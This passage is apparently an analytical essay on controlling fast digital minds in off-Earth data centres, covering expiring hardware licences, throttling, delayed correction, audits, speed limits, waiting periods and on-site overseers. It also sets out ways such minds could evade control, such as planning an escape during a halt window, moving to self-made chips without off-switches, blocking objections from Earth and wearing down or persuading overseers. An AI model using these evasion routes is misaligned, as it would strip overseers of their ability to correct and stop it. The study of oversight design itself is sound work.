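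None of these designs is ready. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, an undated forum post, reports that an early flexHEG prototype worked in a demonstration in November 2024, but that no flexHEG projects were active when the post appeared. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) rates hardware off-switches as "requires R&D", its category for ideas that are plausible but lack working prototypes. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that chips with built-in guarantees would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones at the frontier of AI, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. SpaceX plans to launch its first Starmind satellite in 2027, so the first large computers in space will almost certainly lack hardware off-switches.

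One part of the mechanism has now worked on real hardware. *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) describes a gate between an ordinary processor and the circuit that does a language model's arithmetic. A separate trusted board encrypts each approved job and numbers it in sequence. The gate checks the whole job before releasing any of it, and accepts a job only if its number is higher than the last. In tests, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of the 14,700 altered or repeated ones, and it added about ten microseconds to the start of each job.

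The gate shows that a small circuit can enforce permissions that work only once, but it is not an expiring licence, because unused approvals have no end date. A stock of approved jobs would act as a computation budget, but Earth could not supply it. One pass through El-Hadedy's model yields at most one new token of text and takes 210 jobs of 96 bytes each, so Earth would have to send about 20 kilobytes per token. Each licence from Earth would therefore have to cover far more work. El-Hadedy also does not consider physical attacks and assumes that nobody hostile can reset the chip, since a reset erases the gate's memory of past jobs. The operators of a centre on Mars could probably attack the chip physically and reset it.

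Other engineers are trying to slow chips down instead of stopping them. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, argue that a full shutdown is too drastic because it halts harmless work on the same chip and creates a single point of failure. They simulated an Nvidia A100 and restricted parts of its memory system, which cut performance by up to 80%. The cut took full effect within 80,000 clock cycles, well under a millisecond. Longer delays in one shared memory cut the speed of writing text by 80% but hardly affected the reading of input, while restricting a smaller memory did the reverse. Because each restriction mainly slows one kind of work, an overseer would need to apply several at once. Even after an 80% cut, a mind with a speedup of 1,000 would still have a speedup of 200, so throttling would only give overseers more time.

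Manufacturers may not want to build any of this. Nvidia says its chips contain no kill switches and that such switches are a bad idea, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. America's proposed Chip Security Act would require checks on where exported AI chips are, but CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a clause saying that it doesn't require a kill switch. In July the bill was likely to become part of the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks' office. An overseer who wants licensed chips for a centre on the Moon would probably have to make them a condition of launch.

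### Halting too early and too late

Engineers have long built spacecraft that respond when commands stop arriving. A command-loss timer restarts whenever the spacecraft receives a command. If the timer runs out, the spacecraft switches to another receiver or points its antenna back at Earth, on the assumption that something on board has broken. The timer is meant to restore contact, so it keeps the spacecraft working, whereas an expiring licence would stop it.

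These timers can go off by mistake. In April 1978 the staff who ran NASA's two Voyager probes were busy with a fault on Voyager 1 and forgot to send Voyager 2 a routine command. After a week the timer ran out and the probe switched to its backup receiver, which turned out to be faulty. It later switched back to the main receiver, which failed for good within the hour. Since then engineers have had to use the faulty backup, adjusting the frequency of their signals to suit it.

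A licensing office could be just as forgetful, so it would be safer to automate renewal and have a person step in only to refuse it. Losing the signing keys would be worse, since every licensed mind would halt within L and nobody could restart them. Petrie recommends keeping backup copies of the keys in different places. He also suggests requiring several parties to sign each licence, to protect against theft. But if two-thirds of the parties have to sign, just over a third can halt the whole population by refusing.

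Longer licences reduce false halts and make real ones slower. Suppose that in an average year q outages last longer than the licence allows for, and that b times a year Earth has to stop a real breach by withholding renewal. A day of false halt costs k, and a day of continued breach costs c. Making the licence a day longer saves about qk a year and costs bc, so it is worth doing only if

qk > bc

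For Mars with no relay, any licence shorter than 18 days lapses at every conjunction, so q is 0.46. If operators commit a serious breach once in ten years, b is 0.1. A longer licence is worthwhile unless a day of breach is more than 4.6 times as bad as a day of false halt. Five thousand extra minds at a speedup of 1,000 do about 13,700 years of thinking in a day, and many overseers would consider that far worse than losing a day's work. The formula for L gives a licence long enough to avoid every false halt, but an overseer may sensibly choose a shorter one and accept a halt every 26 months.

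How a halt affects the minds themselves depends largely on whether someone restarts them. A halted mind has no experiences and, unlike a person under general anaesthetic, doesn't age, so when it resumes it has as much subjective life ahead of it as before. By that argument, a temporary halt takes nothing away from it.

There are several objections to this argument. A mind may have a limited number of calendar years ahead of it, because its hardware wears out or its funding ends. At a speedup of 1,000, it would then lose 49 subjective years to an 18-day halt. If its friends kept running on other machines at the same speed, they would be 49 years older when it woke. This is a reason to halt a close community all at once, even though a mistake would then affect more minds. A halt might also be permanent. If there is a one in ten chance that nobody will restart the minds, they face a one in ten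 chance of something very like death, and may dread it long before any licence lapses.

An abrupt halt could also do damage. If some of Petrie's security blocks ran out before others, the chip would keep calculating with parts missing and produce errors. A centre would need enough warning to store its minds. Copying a mind takes nearly two minutes, or 31 subjective hours at a speedup of 1,000, so pausing the mind first would be kinder. The machines that supply power and cooling, and air if people live nearby, should run on simple controllers that need no licence.

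### A design for the Moon, Mars and Neptune

Ansari describes a licensing scheme, from a report by the research organisation RAND, in which an AI chip drops to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. This suits distant minds well. A mind with a speedup of 1,000 would slow to a speedup of 10, and could still think, talk to its neighbours and ask Earth what had gone wrong. In a week at that speed, it would do only as much thinking as in 1.7 hours at full speed.

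The overseer could therefore divide the licence into two stages. At full speed it would last only for P + D, with no allowance for outages. The slow stage would then cover G, and only after that would the chip store its minds and halt. The subjective time before a refusal halts the minds is at most

s(P + D) + rG

where r is the reduced speedup. The next table compares this with a licence that runs at full speed until it expires. It uses a normal speedup of 1,000 and a reduced speedup of 10. The planets are at their farthest from Earth, and there is no relay round the Sun. Earth issues licences every minute for the Moon and every hour for the planets. The longest outage is one day for the Moon and, to be cautious, 18 days for both planets.

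| Place | Time for a stop command to arrive | Full-speed licence | Two-stage licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 21 minutes | 2.7 years | 11 days |
| Mars | 15 days | 49 years | 237 days |
| Neptune | 179 days | 50 years | 1.1 years |

The drawback is that any interruption slows the minds down. Even a one-hour fault would reduce them to a speedup of 10 for about an hour, and each conjunction would slow those on Mars for 18 days, though a relay would prevent most of that slowdown.

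In all three places, the overseer would first send a signed stop command and repeat it until the machines confirmed that they had stopped. It would refuse licence renewals at the same moment, in case someone had blocked the command. Each licence would also contain a computation budget for the agreed number of minds at the agreed speed. If operators on Mars ran 15,000 minds on a budget for 10,000, they would use up each hour's allowance in 40 minutes, and the chips would run slowly for the other 20. The centre would then do hardly more thinking than the agreement allowed, even if nobody on Earth noticed. On the Moon, the overseer would rely mainly on the stop command. The command takes half a subjective year to reach Neptune, so the budget would matter more there.

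The design still leaves the minds 237 subjective days, which is enough time to plan an escape. The most obvious way out would be to move to chips that run without licences. Ansari points out that even on Earth, controls built into chips depend on a handful of companies making nearly all the advanced ones. Minds that ran their own chip factory could leave the switch out. A stop command or a lapsed licence would then halt only the minds still running on chips from Earth.

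## Watching and correcting from Earth

Most breaches wouldn't justify halting a whole population. An overseer would more often want a smaller change, such as fewer copies next month or an end to one kind of experiment. It would watch the minds, send an order, check the result and send another. NASA's engineers already operate a distant machine this way, and the machine has recently had problems.

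### Voyager 1's missing data

On 14 November 2026 an antenna in Canberra picked up Voyager 1's carrier signal, the radio wave that normally carries the probe's data, but it contained no data. NASA announced the fault in *Voyager 1 Engineers Analyze Data Issue, Ready to Confirm Light-day* (2026) four days later, on the day the probe passed one light-day from Earth. Jspace News' *Voyager 1 passed one light-day amid a data outage* (2026) explains that the signal could reach Earth only if the probe's antenna, its transmitter and the computer that aims it were all working. NASA therefore suspects a separate computer, which collects and formats the data, according to IBTimes UK's *NASA's Voyager 1 Hits Historic One Light-Day Milestone*.

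Every test of that suspicion takes a 48-hour round trip. The probe's project manager told NASA that the team normally listens to it every day but sends commands only once a week. A problem that appeared just after the weekly commands could wait seven days for the next ones, which would be 19 years for a mind with a speedup of 1,000. *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day* (Tangermann, 2026) reported on 2 December that the fault was still unexplained. In its latest statement, on 27 November, NASA had said only that the team was working on a diagnosis.

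The probe had a very similar fault in 2023, and the repair shows how engineers work at such a distance. Readable data stopped on 14 November of that year. In response to a command in early March, the probe sent back a copy of the computer's memory. NASA (2024) reported that about 3% of it was corrupted, probably because one chip had failed. Nobody could replace the chip, so the engineers decided to move its software elsewhere in the memory. No free space was large enough to hold it all, so they had to split it into pieces and correct every reference to its old location. On 18 April they moved only the part that formats reports on the probe's own health. Two days later they learned that it worked, and they then moved the rest. The probe was sending science data normally again by June.

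A round trip took 45 hours at the time, so there was time for about 84 in the 158 days before the first repair succeeded. The memory readout and that repair needed two. The engineers must have sent other commands as well, but they probably spent most of the five months working out what to send. They could take that long because a broken chip doesn't get worse. A breach by minds that think and copy themselves might grow the whole time, and at a speedup of 1,000, those 158 days would give them 433 years.

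Voyager 1's fastest responses happen on board. The probe went silent on 18 October 2026, and its signal returned on 20 October before the team had sent any commands to find the fault. JPL's *NASA's Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause* (2026) reports that one group of thrusters had gone offline and the backups had switched on. When the probe's computers detect a problem, they automatically switch to backups, put the craft into a stable state and pause normal work until engineers can investigate. Engineers don't yet know why contact was lost, or whether the November fault is related.

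### Moving, then waiting

In October 2024, Voyager 1 unexpectedly turned off its main radio transmitter and switched to a much weaker one. Engineers didn't yet know the cause, so instead of turning the main transmitter back on right away, they sent a single command on 22 October to confirm that the weaker one was working, according to NASA. They reactivated the main transmitter the following month, and the probe resumed collecting science data in the week of 18 November, NASA reports.

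Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, asked people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to pick up a small block with a remote gripper that could move in two directions and responded after a delay of 0, 1.0, 2.1 or 3.2 seconds. The participants could see the gripper clearly, but not the handle they were moving. When there was a delay, they made a movement, stopped until they saw its effect, and then made the next. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, found that most operators adopted this "move-and-wait" strategy spontaneously, on complex tasks as well as simple ones. Operators who try to steer continuously do badly, and Ferrell's work showed that a delay of 0.3 seconds was enough to spoil their coordination.

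Moving and waiting makes the cost of delay predictable. In outline, the time a task takes is

t = t₀ + N × (t_r + t_d)

Here t₀ is the time without delay, N is the number of corrections, t_r is the operator's reaction time (about 0.2 seconds) and t_d is the delay. A task that takes ten seconds without delay and needs five corrections would take 27 seconds with a delay of 3.2 seconds. Ferrell accurately predicted completion times from measurements he had made with no delay. The effect of the delay depended on how much of the task people could do in one go without looking.

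In a later experiment, researchers used video tape to delay the picture by 3.5 seconds while three people worked with an arm that could move and turn in every direction. They did three tasks, each at a large and a small scale. All three people could do the work by moving and waiting, and the time again rose in proportion to the number of waits. The delay hurt performance most on the parts that needed precision, such as putting an object in exactly the right place.

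This evidence suggests that an overseer should give a few broad orders and avoid tasks that need many fine adjustments. Five successive corrections to a centre on Mars, at its average distance, would mean 2.4 hours of waiting, or 99 subjective days at a speedup of 1,000. The experiments were small, though, and involved hands and blocks. A more serious limitation is that a block stays still while the operator waits. Someone who pours a liquid with a remote arm, and stops when the glass looks full, will find that the arm has kept pouring for the whole delay. An overseer of minds that keep working between orders has the same problem, and it is worse if whatever they are doing speeds up.

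### When correction falls behind

The size of the problem depends on how fast a deviation grows compared with the overseer's response time. Let x be the size of the deviation, for example the computing power that a centre on Mars devotes to forbidden work. If nobody interferes, x grows at a rate a, in proportion to its size. Earth pushes back with strength k, in proportion to the deviation in the latest report. By the time an order takes effect, that report is out of date by a full response time, τ. So

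dx/dt = a·x(t) − k·x(t − τ)

Earth has to choose k. If k is smaller than a, the push is weaker than the growth and the deviation keeps growing. If k is too large, Earth overshoots. Its orders go on cutting computing power after the excess has gone, because they are based on old reports, and the centre ends up well below its allowance. Earth then tries to restore the power and overshoots the other way, and each swing is larger than the last.

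Between these two mistakes lies a range of values of k that work, and it shrinks as growth speeds up. When aτ is 0.1, k can be anything from 1 to 15 times a. When aτ is 0.5, it can be at most 2.5 times a, and at 0.9 only 1.17 times, so Earth would have to know the growth rate almost exactly. At aτ = 1 the range disappears. Correction of this kind therefore works only if

aτ < 1

A deviation that grows at rate a doubles in a time of 0.69/a, so the condition fails for any deviation that doubles in less than about 0.69 response times. For minds with a speedup of 1,000 at Mars's average distance, light delay alone makes the response time 20 subjective days, so the condition fails for deviations that double in less than about 14 subjective days. If the overseer also needs a day on Earth to decide, that limit rises to 1.9 subjective years.

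The table converts this into clock time for several kinds of growth, assuming that copying one mind takes two minutes and that idle machines are available to hold the copies.

| What grows | Doubling time | Longest response time that works | Where an overseer on Earth could correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised copies | 2 minutes | 2.9 minutes | The Moon, if it decides in under three minutes |
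| A plan or rumour that doubles its following every subjective week, at a speedup of 1,000 | 10 minutes | 14.5 minutes | The Moon, and Mars when it is near |
| An economy doubling every three weeks | 21 days | 30 days | Anywhere out to Voyager 1, if it decides within four weeks |
| An economy doubling every year | 1 year | 1.4 years | Anywhere out to Voyager 1, with over a year to decide |

The last two rows cover the growth that Hanson and Karnofsky expect from digital minds, and Earth could keep up with it. Even an institution that took 23 days, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face case, could steer an economy that doubled every three weeks, but with little room for error, since aτ would be 0.76. Speedup matters in this table only where thinking, rather than factory work, determines the pace.

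Deviations that don't grow can also be too fast for Earth. *Performance constraints and compensation for teleoperation with delay*, a study of remote control, describes delay as a limit on how quickly a controller can respond to changes, and its experiment with a human operator agreed with the theory. Suppose the centre's power use swings regularly above and below its allowance, and Earth always cancels exactly the difference in its latest report. If each full cycle lasts more than six response times, the swings get smaller. If it lasts only two, each correction arrives when the swing has reversed, and the swings double in size. For Mars, six response times at a speedup of 1,000 are about 120 subjective days, and Earth would often do better to leave shorter swings alone.

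All of this assumes steady exponential growth, accurate reports and an overseer with no limit on how strongly it can intervene. In practice, unauthorised copies stop multiplying when the machines are full, which limits the breach even if Earth does nothing. But the overseer's power to intervene is also limited. Once it has cut the centre's licence to nothing, it has no stronger order to send, so a deviation too large for that order to correct is out of control whatever the value of aτ.

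A stop order isn't subject to the condition, because it doesn't need to match the size of the deviation. If it works, it stops 15,000 minds as surely as 10,001. But it also halts the innocent minds, and the deviation still grows for a full response time before the order arrives. A sensible overseer might use proportional correction for slow problems and keep a halt ready for faster ones.

### What prediction can and cannot add

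An overseer could instead base its orders on a prediction of what the deviation will be when they arrive. Remote drivers can similarly steer by a prediction of where their vehicle will be. In one experiment, thirty people drove a simulated vehicle at two to five miles an hour over four kinds of terrain, with a transmission delay. In every combination of speed and terrain, they drove better when a display predicted the vehicle's position, and the result was significant at the 99% level or better.

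Under the delayed equation, if Earth knew the growth rate exactly and kept a list of the orders already on their way, it could use an old report to calculate the present deviation and send a suitable correction. The condition aτ < 1 would then no longer apply, however fast the growth.

Prediction can't help with a deviation that begins after the latest report left. The deviation grows by a factor of e^(aτ) before the first correction reaches it, where a is its growth rate and τ is the delay. If minds on Mars run 1,000 times faster than humans and their overseer answers instantly, a new breach that doubles every subjective week grows sevenfold in that time. One that doubles every subjective day grows about 880,000-fold, unless it runs out of machines first. If the true growth rate is higher than overseers on Earth believe, the error in their forecast also multiplies over this period.

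Digital minds are also harder to predict than a vehicle, because minds that wanted to break a rule would have reason to do something that Earth's model left out. The most accurate model of a digital mind would be another copy of it. An overseer could run copies on Earth and watch how they behaved, but each copy would soon diverge from the original, which would be talking to thousands of others on Mars. To keep the forecast accurate, Earth would have to run the whole population a second time, with the same news arriving at the same moments. This would double the number of minds, which would undermine a limit on their number. Prediction is therefore most useful for ordinary growth, such as factory output or power consumption, where the overseer mainly needs a good estimate of a number that nobody is trying to hide.

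### How much Earth can see

This section has so far assumed that Earth receives an accurate report of the deviation. Whether it can depends on the data rate. For minds with speedup s, a link that sends B bits a second carries B/s bits per subjective second. Voyager 1 typically sent 160 bits a second when it entered interstellar space, according to JPL's *NASA Spacecraft Embarks on Historic Journey Into Interstellar Space*. For minds with a speedup of 1,000, the same link would carry 0.16 bits per subjective second, about 0.4% of what one mind would say at the human speech rate of 39 bits per subjective second.

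Lasers do much better than this. In 2024 NASA's Psyche spacecraft used an experimental laser to send test data at up to 25 megabits a second from 226 million km away, close to the average distance of Mars. For minds with a speedup of 1,000, that is 25,000 bits per subjective second. If they compress their speech to 39 bits per subjective second, the laser can carry the speech of about 640 minds, or about 6% of the speech in a centre of 10,000 minds that all talk constantly. The rate falls with the square of the distance, so with Mars at its farthest it would drop to about 8 megabits a second, enough for about 2% of the speech. Clouds over the receiving telescope can also block a laser.

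Speech is only a small part of what a mind does. A complete copy of a mind, which Cannell estimates at 10^14 bytes, would take just over a year to reach Earth through this laser. By then, a mind with a speedup of 1,000 would have experienced about 1,000 more years, so nobody on Earth could study the copy to find out what the mind currently thought.

A count takes far less data to send. A signed statement of how many minds are running, with the hash that ties it to the rest of the log, might take 1,000 bits. The centre could send one every second using 0.004% of the laser's capacity. Earth can therefore receive almost continuous figures for the number of minds, their power use, running time and data traffic, even though people there see only a small fraction of what the minds do.

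More lasers would raise that fraction. Sixteen links like the one on Psyche could carry everything 10,000 minds could say aloud, but nobody could read it all. One mind talking constantly at 160 words a minute, sped up 1,000 times, produces 160,000 words for every minute on Earth. At the average reading speed of 238 words a minute, 670 people would have to read at the same time to keep up. Covering nights and weekends as well would bring the total to about 2,800 full-time staff for one mind.

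| To follow every word of | Readers needed at any moment | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| One mind | 670 | 2,800 |
| The 640 minds one laser can carry | 430,000 | 1.8 million |
| All 10,000 minds | 6.7 million | 28 million |

If the minds were silent nine-tenths of the time, these numbers would be ten times smaller but still unmanageable. An agency with 1,000 full-time readers could read only one in every 1,800 words that a single laser delivered. An overseer would almost certainly use AI reviewers, which could read far more, but it would then have to trust its own digital minds to report on the distant ones.

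### Auditing after the fact

People who check large numbers of records don't usually read them all. They take a random sample, and its reliability hardly depends on the number of records. If a fraction p of the records show a breach and an auditor checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one breach is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of records show a breach, a random sample of 300 will include at least one of them 95% of the time. If each of 10,000 minds leaves one record every subjective hour, a centre running at a speedup of 1,000 produces ten million records in an hour of clock time. The auditor still needs only 300, however fast the minds run. If each record is 500 words long, one person can read the sample in ten and a half hours. Even at Voyager 1's old rate of 160 bits per second, sending it as plain text would take about half a day.

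The operators mustn't be able to change the records once they know which ones Earth will inspect. The hash-chained log from the attestation system solves this. The centre first sends Earth a single hash that depends on every record from the period. Earth then picks a random sample and requests it. The exchange takes about 43 minutes when Mars is at its average distance, or a month for the minds, but that time gives them no advantage because the hash has already fixed the records. The centre has to keep ten million records an hour, so the agreement should require enough storage from the start.

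An audit can still miss a record that was false when it was written, because the hash shows only whether the record has changed since. The launcher and the chips' own meters should therefore write as many of the records as possible, and auditors should compare them with figures the operators can't easily change. If a centre reports 10,000 minds but gives off enough heat for 15,000, its operators should have to explain the difference, which a telescope on Earth might detect without the centre's help.

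Random audits are also almost useless for finding a single breach, though they are good at finding habits. If only one record in ten million shows a breach, a random sample of 300 has a 0.003% chance of including it. Auditors can improve these odds by choosing suspicious records, such as those made during a solar conjunction, but a clever offender would know which records look suspicious.

An audit also needs a penalty to go with it, because by the time Earth finds a breach the minds have already profited. If a breach is worth G to the offenders and the chance of being caught is q, the penalty F deters them only if

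qF > G

If a centre runs 5,000 extra minds for a day and has an even chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed two days of those minds' computing to deter it. Earth can already collect this by deducting it from the centre's next computation budget, and the deduction doesn't have to arrive quickly.

Delay weakens a penalty if the minds care less about the distant future. Suppose minds on Mars run 1,000 times as fast as humans and discount a future loss by 5% per subjective year. If an overseer on Earth takes a day to decide on a penalty, it reaches them after 2.8 subjective years and loses 13% of its force. If a solar conjunction cuts the link for 18 days, the penalty arrives after 49 subjective years and loses 92%, so it would have to be about 12 times as large to deter them equally. Digital minds might be more patient than this because they needn't age, in which case late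 penalties would work better on them than on people.

Earth also needs someone left to punish. An offender could make a temporary copy of itself, have the copy commit the breach, and delete it. Earth could hold the original responsible, but the original might have forgotten the arrangement or never known about it. It is simpler to penalise the whole centre and let its members find the culprit. That is harsh on the innocent, and it gives all the members a reason to watch one another as well as a shared grievance against Earth.

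### Which rules survive the delay

Limits work best on quantities that change slowly. An overseer can cap installed computing power, cooling panel area or factory output, monitor them and adjust its orders as they change. All of these take weeks or longer to grow because they require construction. Minds can be copied too quickly for Earth to enforce a cap on their number in the same way. An agreement should therefore limit the number of idle machines, which Earth can correct in time, and use audits and budgets to make extra copies unprofitable.

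Rules about routine conduct can also work if breaches leave records and an occasional breach does limited harm. Such rules might limit copies' working hours or require their consent before experiments. Auditors would find a centre that regularly ignored such a rule, and Earth could cut its budget. But this protects individual minds only weakly, because a mind may have suffered for subjective years before the auditors read about it. The penalty might prevent the next case but can't undo that one, which is a serious gap for anyone who cares about the minds themselves.

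Rules against one-off acts with permanent effects are hard to enforce from Earth. Examples are deleting a mind that has no other copy, publishing the design for a dangerous weapon, or sending a spacecraft full of unlicensed minds out of reach. A single breach does the damage, checking a sample of the minds' activity will probably miss it, and there may be nobody to penalize. Earth could require a waiting period before such acts so that an objection has time to arrive, but this only helps if something nearer than Earth can enforce it.

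## Delegating to overseers on the spot and limiting speed

When an order from Earth would come too late, Earth has four ways left to enforce its rules. It can limit how fast the minds run, make them wait before certain acts, station an overseer beside them, or fix the rules before departure. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on the control of advanced AI, counts having time to intervene "while intervention can still change the outcome" as a condition of human control. A speed limit or a waiting period gives Earth that time, while an on-site overseer or fixed rules require Earth to trust something on the spot instead.

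### A speed limit

Let A be the longest subjective time that Earth will allow the minds between an act and the response to it. If T is again the overseer's own time, the limit is

s ≤ A / (2d/c + T)

Suppose A is one subjective year, Mars is at its farthest and the overseer needs a day to respond. The total response time is then 24 hours and 44 minutes, nearly all of it the overseer's day, and the minds may run at up to 354 times human speed. If the overseer needed only an hour, the limit would rise to about 5,000 times human speed. If the overseer took 23 days, as OpenAI did over the Hugging Face break-in, it would fall to 16 times. Allowing for an 18-day solar conjunction as well as the overseer's one day lowers the limit to 19 times, so operators on Mars would have a strong commercial reason to pay for a relay round the Sun. The choice of a year is a guess about how much harm the minds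 could do in that time. Anyone who thinks a subjective month is already too long would have to divide these limits by 12.

How much a limit slows work depends on the kind of work. In the earlier example of software changes that each need a ten-minute test, a mind at 354 makes 127 a day instead of 137, a loss of 8%. A mathematician who never waits for anything takes 2.8 times as long over each proof. If the number of minds isn't capped, the owners can make up the lost thinking by running 28,000 minds instead of 10,000, at about the same cost if Hanson is right about the price of speed. With a cap, the centre does about a third as much thinking.

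Owners and their customers would bear most of that loss. The minds would bear some of it too if their lives are limited in calendar years, since ten calendar years would give each of them 3,540 subjective years instead of 10,000. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes the same dilemma for AI systems on Earth, where slowing them to a pace that people can supervise reduces their value. But here the size of the loss depends mainly on the overseer's working hours, and the overseer loses nothing by being slow. The agreement could set the limit by formula, so that owners who pay for a night shift on Earth could run their minds faster. The overseer would then be taking money from the people it oversees, which is a reason to collect the money as a tax and have someone else spend it.

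Competition gives owners a reason to exceed a speed limit. In *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, a paper on the economics and risks of faster computing, Sandberg (2018) explains that firms normally buy speed until the next increase costs more than it earns. When the fastest firm takes nearly everything, a firm can profit by running inefficiently fast for a while, because its slower rivals go out of business. He reports claims that a one-millisecond lead in share trading is worth from hundreds of millions to billions of dollars. A centre that secretly ran at 1,000 while its rivals kept to 354 would finish in a day what took them nearly three.

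Sandberg still thinks governments can impose speed limits, and he cites the delays used on stock markets to discourage high-frequency trading. An exchange can enforce a delay more easily, because every trade passes through its own computers, whereas on Mars the operators run the machines. A fast mind can always pretend to be slow, so timing its answers from outside wouldn't help, and the check has to be in the chips.

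In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes chips that let a "governor" set a model's maximum speed. One method he suggests is for each chip's hardware to enforce a list of the other chips it may connect to. This would suit digital minds because limiting the number of chips a mind can run on limits its speed, which a computation budget doesn't do.

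Aguirre would also require regular reports on any model that performs more than 10^18 arithmetic operations a second, and would ban rates above 10^20. He says the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version. But his aim is to prevent superintelligence on Earth, and a cap on arithmetic limits speed only roughly. If a second of human thought took 10^17 operations, his upper limit would allow a speedup of 1,000. If better software cut that to 10^15, the same limit would allow a speedup of 100,000. Aguirre concedes that his caps will become harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper, and that better algorithms may make them irrelevant or force governments to tighten them.

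Excess heat or work finished too early might reveal that an owner is exceeding the speed limit. At brain-like efficiency, a mind gives off 7 kW of heat at a speedup of 354 and 20 kW at 1,000. A century of one mind's thought takes at least 103 days at the limit of 354. The limit can also fail when every owner on Mars obeys it. If the overseer starts taking ten days to decide instead of one, minds running at 354 have nearly ten subjective years before an order arrives. The overseer should therefore publish its response times, and the limit should fall when they lengthen.

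### A waiting period

A speed limit slows everything the minds do, most of which is harmless, whereas a waiting period applies only to acts that nobody can undo. The minds announce such an act and then wait 2d/c + T, long enough for an objection to come back. In the Mars example, the wait is 24 hours and 44 minutes, or 2.8 subjective years at a speedup of 1,000. The minds can do other work in the meantime, but a project that needs several such acts in a row has to wait before each one.

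Operators might pretend to have sent a notice, or block it on the way. The machines on Mars could guard against this by starting the count only when a signed receipt arrives from Earth. The receipt takes one round trip and Earth then has T left to object, so the wait is no longer than before. Operators could still let the receipt in and block the objection. The most serious acts should therefore need signed consent from Earth, with silence counting as refusal. Under that rule, a solar conjunction without a relay would block every act on the list for 18 days.

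Someone has to decide in advance what the machine may do without waiting for approval. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with AI systems that build and defend software, gives this job to an accountable person, who defines an "action envelope" of things the machine may do at full speed, with an audit afterwards. The paper's test is workable. An act belongs in the envelope if the organisation can reverse it within a time it can tolerate. Cutting off a computer that is leaking data would qualify. Anything outside the envelope waits for approval, and if it can't wait, the machine isn't able to do it.

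The easiest acts for a distant centre to list are those that hardware can block. A storage system can prevent the last copy of a mind from being deleted, and a launch pad can stay locked. Chips can reject new firmware, including any that would change the launcher or the procedure for amending the rules. Sandberg's examples of irreversible acts are using up a nonrenewable resource and releasing information. A lock on a fuel tank would prevent the first, but information is much harder to contain, because a mind that remembers the design of a weapon can describe it to a neighbour.

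Stock exchanges work from a list of this kind, halting trading when prices move by a preset amount. *Who Can Say No?* praises the arrangement because the people who wrote the rule were calm. Sandberg is more doubtful. He argues that a halt needs a trigger that is both necessary and sufficient for trouble, because a trigger that isn't sufficient will cause false alarms and one that isn't necessary will miss some troubles. Circuit breakers stop the events that somebody described beforehand and may let through everything else, which creates a false sense of security. Without committing any listed act, minds at a speedup of 1,000 could change their customs, schooling and loyalties in many small, reversible steps until nobody could go back.

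The rule also handles emergencies badly. Sandberg points out that waiting in a dangerous state can be worse than taking a risk. A centre whose cooling has failed, for example, may have seconds to decide which machines to sacrifice. The rule therefore needs an exception for emergencies, but minds that resent the wait would soon start inventing them, so somebody nearby has to judge whether each one is real.

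If an operator skips the waiting period, Earth will find out only afterwards, from a missing mind in the log or a rocket in flight. Careless approval is harder to notice. If each of 10,000 minds makes one request per subjective year, Earth receives about 27,000 requests a day. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this condition "oversight saturation", in which reviewers come to trust whatever the machine shows them, approve requests by reflex and eventually lose the skill to judge them. This can happen long before anything visibly fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes the stronger claim that overseeing wears away the abilities it requires. It recommends automating checks that need no judgement and regularly measuring how well reviewers perform. An overseer on Earth could insert requests that deserve refusal and count how many are approved. Reducing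 the number of requests would help more. At one request per mind per subjective century, Earth would receive about 270 a day and could read them properly.

### An overseer on the spot

An on-site overseer that runs at 1,000 times human speed can think for a subjective hour and respond in 3.6 seconds, whether it is on the Moon or Neptune. That is fast enough to stop unauthorised copies, which, beyond the Moon, spread too fast for Earth to correct. Empires had the same problem. As Sandberg puts it, an empire can't function if a rebellious province can entrench itself before the capital can learn of the revolt and send troops. One solution was to give power to local governors, who could act at once.

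The local governor could be an emulation of a trusted person. People have long experience of judging one another's characters, and digital minds can be tested much better than by interview. *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* describes how people could run copies of themselves for years to see how a choice turns out, or present copies with the same argument from different speakers to expose a bias. Earth could test a candidate for overseer in the same way. With the candidate's consent, it could run copies at a speedup of 1,000 for a year and see how a thousand subjective years in office, including bribes and flattery, changed them. It could not test how the particular minds living on Mars would affect them.

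A single year of duty would also last a thousand subjective years, and nobody has ever held an office for that long. Even short watches are hard on human attention. *Human-controllable AI* notes that people who continuously monitor a reliable system become less sensitive to abnormalities. People on Earth could deal with both problems by storing a sealed copy of the overseer at the site and starting it afresh every subjective month, or 44 minutes of ordinary time. No overseer would then serve long enough to grow bored or make close friends.

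But each newcomer would know only what its predecessors had written down, and all would have the same weaknesses. The minds would have about 12,000 chances a year to find an argument that worked on the overseer, and they would remember failed attempts that the new overseer did not. There would also be 12,000 retired overseers a year. Deleting them would be hard to defend in an agreement that protects minds from deletion, so the centre would have to store them or keep them running slowly.

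An AI system built for the job might not tire or get lonely, and it could be much simpler than a mind. *Glass Box at Orbit* (Barma, Sanneboyina and Yadav, 2026) proposes something like this for a small satellite, which faces a smaller version of the same problem. From 550 km up, the satellite can communicate with the ground for about ten minutes of each 96-minute orbit and must operate alone for the other 86. Glass Box is a program that sits between the satellite's AI and its hardware and checks every action the AI proposes against six conditions. Spare power must be at least half a watt, the temperature between −20 and 70°C, the battery more than 20% charged, and the chance of a collision less than one in 10,000. Radiation must also be low enough, and the AI's confidence in its conclusion must be high enough.

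The program then approves the action, blocks it, or flags it. When it flags an action, it substitutes a safe one and requests an early radio link to report the problem. Seven more rules govern sequences of events. One requires the satellite to report any flagged anomaly within two orbits, and another keeps it in a protective mode until its recovery is confirmed.

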